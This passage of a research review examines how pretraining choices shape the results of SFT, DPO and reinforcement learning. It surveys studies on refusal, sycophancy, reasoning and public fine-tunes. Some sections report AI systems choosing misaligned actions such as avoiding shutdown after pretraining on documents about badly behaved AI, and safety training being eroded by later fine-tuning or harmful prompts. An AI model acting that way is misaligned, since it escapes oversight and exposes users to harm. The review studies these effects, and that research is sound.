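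The data a checkpoint was trained on most recently can matter too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained one early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint on another 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text (harmful requests with unsafe drafts and critiques of them). Both versions then received the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO. They refused harmful requests about equally often after SFT, but DPO lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version. In runs that varied the order of the data, the safety text reduced this drop only if it came last.

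Ordinary pretraining shuffles its data, so neighbouring checkpoints should differ much less than these two versions. The effect also nearly vanished when the researchers started from a checkpoint trained on about 4 trillion tokens, where the added text was about 0.01% of the total instead of 1%. It is therefore mainly a concern for early checkpoints. Testing several early checkpoints close together shows how much the latest data matters, and a second pretraining run with the data in another order is a stronger check.

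Mid-training deliberately changes the data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measured how much more often a model abandons its earlier verdict when the user states the opposite opinion than when the user makes a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. On a plot against tokens, the jump would look like a behavior that emerges after enough pretraining. Researchers can avoid this mistake by marking stage boundaries on the plot and drawing conclusions about token count only within a stage.

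### A steady rise

In an early study of this kind, *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took checkpoints spaced evenly through the pretraining of OLMo 1B and fine-tuned them in two ways. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on four tasks, such as summarizing news, with 6,000 examples per task. They also trained every checkpoint on a general instruction mixture and tested the resulting models on standard benchmarks.

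On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the score without fine-tuning rose during pretraining, and fine-tuning added nothing at any point. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the score without fine-tuning stayed flat during pretraining. Fine-tuning raised it at every checkpoint, and the gain grew until about step 424,000, or roughly 1.8 trillion tokens.

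We would expect *P* to rise while *B* stays flat if pretraining makes a behavior easier to learn without producing it. The later checkpoints learned more from the same examples, although their scores beforehand were about the same as those of the earlier checkpoints. But the models were near chance on these tasks before this training, and accuracy near chance can hide real progress. A finer measure, such as the probability of the correct label, might have risen all along. Some checkpoints may also have needed more passes through the data than the fixed number Sun and Dredze used.

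They conclude that fine-tuning helps least on tasks the model already learns in pretraining. But the HellaSwag models were trained on general instructions, while the MNLI models were trained on MNLI itself, so the difference in recipe may explain part of the contrast. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is better evidence because its score also stayed flat in pretraining but improved after general instruction training alone.

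### A threshold

Some recipes may do nothing until a certain point in pretraining and work after it. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since it needs some correct answers to reward. Researchers often judge how ready a base is by its **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

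and the test score is the average over all questions. In practice, experimenters sample *n* answers to a question, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong.

Two checkpoints with the same pass@1 can have very different values of pass@32. Suppose one has a 2% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while the other always solves 2% of the questions and never solves the rest. The first has a pass@32 of 48%, and the second has a pass@32 of 2%. With groups of 32 answers and rewards only for correctness, GRPO could learn from about half the questions with the first checkpoint and from none with the second.

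Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, looked for the point where reinforcement learning starts to work. They pretrained a 1B model with OLMo 2's architecture on 50 billion tokens and trained its checkpoints on mathematics problems in these ways:

- reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO with 32 answers per question, a reward for the correct final answer and a small reward for format;
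- SFT on one written solution per question, chosen at random;
- SFT on all the available solutions, an average of 23 per question;
- either kind of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

Each post-training run continued until the model stopped improving. The original checkpoints were tested with eight worked examples in the prompt, which gave the best results for them, and the post-trained models were tested with none.

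On grade-school problems, reinforcement learning already worked after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb recommends 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. Whether reinforcement learning beat SFT depended on how many solutions SFT used. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone had a higher pass@1 than SFT on one solution and did as well as the same SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But SFT alone on all 23 solutions had the highest pass@8 and pass@32, and following it with reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1.

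The 4-billion figure is a best case. Some random seeds failed to improve between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and Bansal and colleagues plotted the successful ones. One failed run at 4 billion tokens earned only the format reward on held-out problems, and its pass@32 on the test got worse. If the chance of a successful run rises gradually over this range, a plot of the best seeds would still show a sudden threshold, while the average over all seeds would show a gradual increase. A plot of every seed would show how the best runs differ from the average.

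A falling learning rate probably did not cause this early change, because the published schedule still had the rate above 90% of its peak at 10 billion tokens. The data matters more, since about 20% of the text was mathematics and the mix was drawn from the one Ai2 used for OLMo 2's mid-training, which also contains instruction data. A model pretrained on ordinary web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens for the same change.

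Reinforcement learning also helped on competition problems, which were harder, but it stayed behind SFT followed by reinforcement learning throughout the run. A 4B model pretrained on the same text started higher but gained no more than the 1B model. Mixing another 10 billion mathematics-heavy tokens into the 1B model's pretraining substantially increased its gain, although more than a billion of those tokens were solutions to problems in the style of the test.

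Bansal and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's pass@k before reinforcement learning with its score afterward. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally finished higher, so they suggest using it to predict whether training will work, since measuring it takes little compute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores rise during pretraining, and almost any other measure that rises would predict the result as well. Pass@k also predicts the final score rather than the gain. It could not have predicted which seeds would fail at 4 billion tokens, because they all started from the same checkpoint. A better test would use checkpoints from different runs with equal pass@1 but different pass@32.

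Pass@k may predict results mostly because it measures general ability. If its main importance were that weak models produce too few correct answers to learn from, sampling more answers should help them. Bansal and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B with either 5 or 64 answers per question, and the final scores were similar, even when they trained on problems the model rarely solved.

Reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues interpret the rise in pass@32 as the model discovering new ways to reason, but the rise doesn't establish that the solutions were new. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of solving a question from 0.1% to 5%, pass@32 goes from 3% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the question occasionally before reinforcement learning.

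### A rise and then a fall

More pretraining can also make a recipe's result worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of three models, including OLMo 1B. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that performed best on the target task, and they averaged the results of three runs.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo 1B kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. It also did about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, similar to models pretrained on half as many tokens. Performance after fine-tuning began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

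Springer and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing sensitivity to parameter changes. Early in pretraining, the base improves quickly and fine-tuning does little damage. Later, the base improves slowly while the damage from a change of the same size keeps growing. Once the damage grows faster than the base improves, more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

They work this out for a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength *s* removes *s*² from the error. If random noise of variance *v* then disturbs every weight, that feature adds 2*dvs* to the error, where *d* is the network's width. Learning it does more harm than good if

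*s* < 2*dv*.

Larger disturbances therefore bring the turning point forward, because features stop being worth learning sooner.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the public OLMo checkpoints also differ in learning rate. To remove this difference, they pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. Noise of a fixed size did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model removed the decline on some tasks but not others.

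The 7B OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The 1B model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio sets the turning point, a 7B model would reach it only after more than 17 trillion tokens. The 7B result is therefore compatible with the theory, but there is little evidence that larger models decline.

The main reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), measured how much small random changes to the parameters altered the predictions of several models during pretraining. SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B were trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. Their sensitivity to the parameter changes stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when it began to fall. At the same point, SmolLM3 also began to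 lose more of its abilities in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from lowering the learning rate, not from the number of tokens alone.

The small models in the earlier experiment all finished at a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain their growing sensitivity. But their rates fell gradually over the whole run, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens spent far more steps at low rates than one trained on 4 billion, which could also have made it more sensitive. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the length of the constant stage and keeping the final decay the same. Rofin and colleagues admit that their evidence is correlational. Developers also often change the data when they lower the rate, which could produce a sudden jump too.

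*P* may have fallen only because the recipe's updates had become too large for the later checkpoints. *B* was still rising, so the fall doesn't mean that pretraining took something away. Rofin and colleagues found that 1B models fine-tuned at lower learning rates kept more of their general abilities, even when they fitted the training data equally well. The type of recipe probably matters too. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, SFT lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their curve may describe SFT better than post-training in general.

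### Refusal, honesty and sycophancy

No published study appears to have applied one full post-training recipe to successive checkpoints of a pretraining run and then measured refusal or honesty. The closest is *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), which took TinyLlama checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion pretraining tokens and fine-tuned each on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The checkpoints with more pretraining lost their safety training faster at first, and the decline then slowed.

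The paper's explanation is that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with the amount of pretraining data. A general increase in sensitivity to fine-tuning would also explain the faster initial loss. Three checkpoints from the last third of one run can't separate these explanations or show when in pretraining a model becomes able to learn refusal.

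Other series measure a behavior at each checkpoint without applying a recipe. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measures sycophancy at 741 checkpoints, and the curves differ between models. K2-Horizon 3.7B was sycophantic from its first published checkpoint, with no clear trend afterwards. Apertus 8B was rarely sycophantic during pretraining, and its score rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with SFT. Measuring only one run would have been misleading about when sycophancy begins.

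How sycophancy is defined matters as well. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model lines. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt. When the user objected to an answer the model had already given, base models seldom dropped it, but every post-trained checkpoint did. In the larger series, many base models did abandon an earlier verdict, but the experimenters had written that verdict for the model, which may make it easier to give up than the model's own answer.

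Pretraining may supply the concepts behind traits such as malice or sycophancy very early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in OLMo 3 7B's internal activations that correspond to such traits. Directions found after 0.22% of pretraining still pushed the finished chat model towards the trait when added to its activations. Later training therefore preserves something from the first checkpoints, but this result doesn't show how easily SFT or DPO could bring out or suppress the trait at each checkpoint.

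Running a recipe on successive checkpoints needn't take much compute. Kim and Kim's refusal recipe uses only 1,280 examples, so a researcher could apply it to dozens of checkpoints, with several seeds each, and plot refusal of harmful and harmless requests as separate curves.

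## Base models altered in one known respect

Even checkpoints from one pretraining run can differ in several ways at once. To get closer to a single cause, an experimenter can change one ingredient of a base model A to make a second base, A′, and apply the same recipe to both. The interaction contrast then measures how much that ingredient changes the recipe's effect. This is the strongest design for attribution because A and A′ share the same architecture, tokenizer and chat template, and nearly all the same data.

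If base models A and A′ come from separate pretraining runs, part of the difference between them is due to chance, and repeating the post-training doesn't show how much. Starting both from the same saved checkpoint removes most of this problem.

### Raising or lowering the probability of one answer

Clay and colleagues changed how likely a model was to produce one line from a film. They raised the probability in one copy with SFT in which a fifth of the examples were that line, and lowered it in another by training the model to increase its loss on the line. Then they ran reinforcement learning that gave a reward only when a response contained the whole line. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples in which each model produced the line, before and after reinforcement learning.

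| Model | Probability raised | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 |

The lowered copies and the unaltered Qwen3 8B, the largest of the four models, started at zero and stayed there. Clay and colleagues count the unaltered Qwen3 1.7B as a failure too, but its odds rose about 23-fold. Qwen2 7B made no progress for about 40 steps before it improved rapidly, so Qwen3 1.7B may only have needed more steps.

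Partial credit based on how many characters separated the response from the line helped some of the models. The unaltered Qwen3 1.7B reached 48.8% and Qwen2 1.5B reached 7.0%, but Qwen3 8B stayed at zero.

The second task was a problem from the 2025 AIME with the answer 117, and the model was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

| Reward | Probability raised | Unaltered | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
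| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Correct answer only | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Partial credit for steps | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0.0 |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach behaviors that are almost absent from the base. Their successes started from 0.5% and 3.9%, so the evidence covers rare behaviors but not absent ones. Starting probability can't fully explain whether a model learns a behavior, since the unaltered model stalled here from 3.9% while Qwen2 7B learned the film line from 3.5%.

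With partial credit, the average reward of the model with the lowered probability rose to about 0.6, the reward for completing all five steps without the right answer or for giving the near miss 118. The model seems to have relearned the method while still avoiding the right answer, 117, which suggests that lowering the probability also did something other than remove an ability.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, derive a similar barrier mathematically. If the base gives the correct response with probability α, raising that to 1 − ε takes on the order of

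(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward checks, where γ measures how clearly each correct token can be told apart from the alternatives. The 1/α is the average number of attempts before a correct response turns up, which is 28 for a start of 3.5% and about 210 for 0.48%. A model that guesses among *k* tokens at each of *N* positions has α = *k*^−*N*. With ten tokens and twenty positions, that means 10²⁰ attempts. A reward that checks the response after every token brings the number down to the order of *kN*, or 200. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and that each prompt has one correct response, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts numbers for real models.

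### Giving Llama Qwen's habits

A style of reasoning can be altered in the same way. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B identically with PPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Both started low, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already used four habits more than Llama did: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

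They then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits, a step they call priming. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. In control runs, priming with empty reasoning or with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone weren't enough. Solutions that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well for priming as correct ones.

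But priming is itself SFT, so the experiment can equally be described as applying two recipes to the same unchanged base: reinforcement learning alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It shows that a little post-training can supply what Llama lacked, which if anything makes pretraining look less decisive. Priming improved Qwen too, so a primed Llama that matches an unprimed Qwen doesn't show that the families are equal under the same recipe.

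To get closer to pretraining, Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, then trained one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group before reinforcement learning. The copy trained on pages with the habits did about as well as Qwen, while the control improved little. The two groups of pages may also have differed in subject or quality, and the rewriting model was told to include the habits only for the first group. But both groups had the same format and amount of text, so the habits are the most likely cause.

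These experiments show that the habits are enough to close the gap on Countdown. They are weaker evidence that a base model must have the habits before reinforcement learning, because Mistral Small learned to check and backtrack during that training in *SimpleRL-Zoo*.

### Mid-training Llama for reinforcement learning

*OctoThinker* makes larger changes to the same Llama 3.2 3B. Under one GRPO recipe, Qwen2.5 3B improved steadily, while Llama learned to put an answer in a box immediately and then repeat itself up to the length limit. The experimenters gave copies of Llama 20 billion tokens of different mid-training data and repeated the reinforcement learning on each:

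- One collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to large gains, but another, FineMath-4plus, led to small gains and the same repetition.
- Replacing a tenth of the web pages with short worked solutions added nothing after reinforcement learning. Long reasoning traces added a lot but made training unstable.
- Making 1% of the mix instruction data improved results with the short solutions and kept response lengths steadier.

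Good mathematical web pages helped without added question-and-answer data when the amount of text was held fixed. Liu and colleagues' experiment on the same Llama model had not settled whether they would.

Some of the benefit of mid-training appeared only after reinforcement learning. Checkpoints taken after 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores beforehand, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterward.

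The final version used 200 billion tokens of mostly web text, then 20 billion tokens from one of three mixes. On four mathematics tests, the average score before reinforcement learning rose from 10.6% for the original Llama to 23.5% with the long-reasoning mix, 25.5% with short solutions and 27.3% with both. After reinforcement learning, the long-reasoning version moved from lowest of the three to highest and performed about as well as Qwen2.5 3B. The other two were slightly behind, by margins small enough that chance could explain the change of order.

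Training kept collapsing, so the experimenters switched partway through to a longer prompt and a gradually rising length limit. The early comparisons of data and the final models therefore used different recipes. For the last stage, the experimenters also chose question sets that resembled the tests, some of them drawn from the same benchmarks' training problems. Llama's improvement is real, but some of it may not carry over to less familiar mathematics.

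### Reasoning data in pretraining or in SFT

Mid-training starts from a model whose earlier data is largely unknown. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, avoided this problem by pretraining four 8B models from scratch at Nvidia, each on a trillion tokens. One received only general text. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens were reasoning data: a small set of high-quality traces, a large and varied set of uneven quality, or both. All four then received SFT on the high-quality set. The scores are average percentages, and they can be compared only within a column because the tests after SFT were harder.

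| Reasoning data in pretraining | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the two larger reasoning sets, thereby crossing pretraining data with SFT data. The three reasoning bases averaged 45.0 after SFT on the high-quality set and 31.4 after SFT on the larger sets. The plain base scored 29.9 and about 25.0. (The last figure is correct only if the plain base's published average of 26.6 covers all three SFT sets, as the reasoning bases' average does.) Better SFT data therefore raised the average by 13.6 points for the reasoning bases and 4.9 for the plain one, a difference of 8.7 points. In mathematics, the reasoning bases led by 16 points after the high-quality set but by only about 1 after the others, so a poor recipe can hide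 nearly all of a base's advantage.

Akter and colleagues then gave the plain base twice as much SFT to see whether it could catch up. It scored 34.0, below the weakest reasoning base's 37.3, and they conclude that SFT can't replace reasoning data in pretraining, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. About three quarters of the gap comes from a single coding test, and the plain base was slightly ahead in science. The reasoning bases had also seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and doubling the SFT data added far less than that. The experiment shows that a large amount of early reasoning data helps, but it can't separate the benefit of timing from that of quantity.

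After reinforcement learning, the base with both sets averaged 56.7% and the plain base 37.9%. Part of this lead comes from the plain base getting worse. On two general-knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the plain base's average fell from 47.1% before post-training to 38.9% after it, while the other base's rose from 54.5% to 64.9%. The test settings changed between the two measurements, so the fall may reflect answers that the checker couldn't parse. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether it does.

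The bases in the last two rows of the table started equal and finished 4.3 points apart. Akter and colleagues describe this as a hidden benefit of high-quality pretraining data that SFT brings out. But SFT used the same high-quality set as pretraining, so the better model had already trained on those examples. Its advantage could come from the extra training on them, and SFT on a different high-quality set would test this.

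### Documents about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the same design to study whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training data. They compared four 6.9B-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens, including mid-training. One received ordinary data, and another received data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. In a version that took less compute, they trained a finished ordinary base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents.

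Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. All the models received the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

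| Pretraining data | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 → 34.9 | 39.6 → 29.2 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 → 30.8 | 21.7 → 24.6 |
| Bad AI behavior, throughout | 50.8 → 26.9 | 40.1 → 19.0 |
| Bad AI behavior, at the end | 73.5 → 45.7 | 67.9 → 39.0 |
| Good AI behavior, throughout | 9.2 → 13.2 | 5.9 → 9.6 |
| Good AI behavior, at the end | 0.9 → 15.2 | 0.6 → 12.6 |

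The two versions with documents throughout give the cleanest comparison, because both received the same amount of synthetic text about AI and only the behavior described in it differed. On the covered situations, they were 41.6 points apart before post-training and 13.7 points apart after, so post-training removed about two thirds of the difference.

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary base's 44.7% and the 50.8% in the third row may reflect a failure to understand the questions more than a leaning towards misalignment. The scores of 68% to 74% are much better evidence that documents about badly behaved AI can make a model choose as those systems do.

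In the third row, the model given documents about bad behavior throughout training started 6.1 points above the ordinary one and finished 8.0 points below it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for post-training to target. Adding the same kind of documents at the end had the opposite effect, but that model also received about a tenth as many of them, so either timing or quantity could explain the difference. Each base model comes from a single run, and the published error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

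How long these differences last probably depends on the recipe. The recipe's safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic content, while the test covers deception and power-seeking. Examples aimed at the tested behaviors might have brought the bases much closer together, as refusal examples did in the *FalseReject* grid. Ai2's Olmo 3 7B, which had more pretraining and fuller post-training, scored 15.2% on the covered situations without any of these documents, so some of the benefit may be specific to weak models.

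### Differences that reappear after more training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that similar scores after post-training hid a difference between base models. They pretrained 1.7B models on either ordinary web data or an altered version, in which they rewrote harmful pages as educational material, added refusals and moral lessons, and marked harmful passages with a special warning token. Before post-training, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary base and 11% on the altered one. After instruction tuning with safety examples, both rates were close to zero.

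They then fine-tuned both models on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. The success rate rose to 38.8% for the ordinary model but only 8.4% for the altered one. An experimenter who had stopped after instruction tuning would have concluded that the choice of base made no difference.

Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time and measured the success rate after the mathematics training:

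| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

The remaining drop, to about 8%, occurred in models trained with the warning token. A tenth of the safety completions used in their instruction tuning also contained the token, so their post-training recipe differed slightly from that of the other models. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is therefore the fairest estimate of the effect of pretraining.

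Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering alone makes a model less safe. Their evidence is a five-point rise between single runs, which could be chance if runs vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The total fall of 18.8 points is much too large to be chance, but part of it came from refusal dialogues, which are ordinary post-training data moved to an earlier stage.

### From altered bases to released models

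If adding an ingredient to Llama makes it behave like Qwen, the ingredient is sufficient to produce that behavior, but Qwen's developers may have produced it another way. A stronger test would also remove the ingredient from Qwen. Gandhi and colleagues came close to this when they primed Qwen with empty reasoning, after which it stopped using the four habits and trained less well.

The amounts of added data are also artificial. Akter and colleagues made reasoning data a fifth of all pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered question. Effects at these levels may be a poor guide to the effects of naturally occurring amounts. Testing several amounts would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only above a minimum, but among these experiments only *OctoThinker* tried more than two amounts of the same data.

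The compute needed for training is the reason for most of the single runs and for model sizes of 8B or less. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so training each of their four main bases three times would take about 240,000. At the same rate, adding a billion tokens to a finished base would take only about 40 GPU-hours, plus post-training, so researchers could repeat runs and test several amounts of added data. But this design only tests data that a model sees late, and in Tice and colleagues' results, documents about bad behavior lowered the final misalignment rate when they were present throughout training and raised it when they came at the end.

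## Public fine-tunes and leaderboards as evidence

Most researchers can't afford to pretrain altered base models, but even without a training budget they can study the thousands of models that other people have fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Most uploaders name the model they started from, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard scored more than 4,000 of these models on the same six tests of instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

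Public fine-tunes form a very large table of base models and recipes, but nobody designed it as an experiment. Developers trained the combinations that interested them and uploaded the results they liked, so the data needs a lot of cleaning, and cleaning can't fix all of its faults.

### Building the table

The first step is to trace each model back to its pretrained base. The leaderboard has a "Base model" column, but *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model listed there is usually itself a fine-tune. The researchers instead looked for a base's full name in the model's own name, then for a family name and a matching parameter count, and finally for a matching architecture and parameter count. For Llama 3 8B, they accepted only models with 7.8 to 8.3 billion parameters,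 because many developers use Llama's architecture without its weights. They excluded models whose base was still unclear, leaving 3,360 of the 4,576 models.

The next step is to remove near-copies. Many uploads are quantized versions (the same model stored at lower precision), merges that combine the weights of several fine-tunes, or further fine-tunes of one popular fine-tune. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that counting these as independent models makes results look more precise than they are. For example, Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared eight post-training runs from one starting model, including a released model and two student models distilled from it. A shared pattern explained 28% of the variance in a run's gains across problems among the five unrelated runs, and 45% when all eight were included.

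Each starting model then needs a score on the same tests, so that the table can show each fine-tune's gain over its starting model. The scoring also needs checking. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models in February 2025 after finding that its mathematics test had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

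Finally, the researcher fits the two-way model with an extra term for the developer, since one team's models may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the recipe:

gain = average + base + recipe + base-by-recipe interaction + developer + noise.

This works only if enough recipes appear on more than one base. Suppose recipes 1 and 2 both appear on base A, but only recipe 1 appears on base B. A fit without the interaction fills the empty cell with

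*y*_B2 = *y*_B1 + *y*_A2 − *y*_A1,

which assumes that the recipes differ by the same amount on both bases, the very thing a cross is meant to test.

Hardy and colleagues fitted a related model to the leaderboard's scores. Differences between the tests accounted for 43.1% of the variance, the contributor for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2% and its type of post-training for 1.9%. The interaction between architecture and type of post-training accounted for only 0.2%, but these categories are too coarse to show whether individual recipes work equally well on every base. "Chat model" covers many recipes, so one that helps Llama and another that harms it can cancel out within the category.

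The three-way term for architecture, contributor and type of post-training was 8.0%, forty times as large. Contributors often have their own recipes, so this term may include some of the missing interaction. Hardy and colleagues advise against reading much into such terms, because many combinations have few models or none and the quality of the model descriptions is unknown.

### How selection creates a recipe effect

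Suppose two recipes, R and S, both add 4 points on average to either of two bases. R always adds 4 points, while S adds 12 in half of the attempts and loses 4 in the other half. Base A starts at 40% and base B at 60%. Teams with recipe R mostly choose A, teams with recipe S mostly choose B, and nobody uploads a model that got worse.

| | R on A | R on B | S on A | S on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
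| True average score | 44% | 64% | 44% | 64% |
| Uploaded models | 80 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Average uploaded score | 44% | 64% | 52% | 72% |

The uploaded S models average 68% and the R models 48%, although the recipes are equally good on average. Of this 20-point gap, 12 points come from the choice of base, and comparing models within each base removes them. The other 8 come from failures missing from the uploads, and would remain however many more models were uploaded.

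Selection can also hide a real interaction. If S succeeds in only a quarter of attempts on A, its true average gain there is zero, 4 points less than on B. But every uploaded S model still shows a 12-point gain on either base. The only sign of the difference is that fewer S models are uploaded for A, which could equally mean that fewer teams tried S there.

This kind of instability is realistic, since some of Bansal and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs failed while others from the same checkpoint succeeded. A team that tries its recipe on three bases and releases only the best result creates a similar bias. Public releases are therefore most useful when one team applied a recipe to several bases and published every result.

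### The base as a common cause

Models fine-tuned from a strong base tend to score higher on every test. Across a whole leaderboard, models that reason well will therefore tend to be good at mathematics, even if no recipe that improves reasoning also improves mathematics. Jin and colleagues treat the base as a common cause of the scores and look for relationships among models that share a base. They also hid some scores of Qwen2.5 14B fine-tunes and estimated them from the remaining scores. Their errors were smaller when they used only models with that base than when they used the whole leaderboard.

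The main analysis covers fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. For each base, it splits the variation in the six scores into statistically independent sources. It then searches for three underlying abilities, calculated from the scores by the same formula for every base, that can be ordered so that each affects only those after it. The strength of these effects can differ between bases. The resulting order is general reasoning, instruction following, then mathematics.

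The last link, from instruction following to mathematics, is about twice as strong for Qwen. A one-unit rise in instruction following raises mathematics by 0.54 to 0.59 units in the Qwen models and by 0.27 to 0.31 in the Llama models. If these estimates are right, a recipe that teaches only instruction following should improve mathematics more on Qwen than on Llama. This would be a base-by-recipe interaction found entirely in public data.

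In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on prompts from IFEval, the leaderboard's instruction-following test, paired with responses written by GPT-4. The table shows percentage scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 |
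| Qwen2.5 14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 |

Only the Qwen models improved in mathematics, so the direction fits, but the gains were smaller than expected. The estimated links imply gains of roughly 9 to 12 points for the Llama model and the two Qwen models, which gained 0, 5 and 3. One reason may be that the training prompts came from the test itself, so the models may have learned to do well on IFEval without becoming much better at following instructions in general. Another may be that the formula for instruction following includes the mathematics score, with a weight of 0.77 against 0.93 for IFEval, so part of the estimated link may come from how instruction following is defined.

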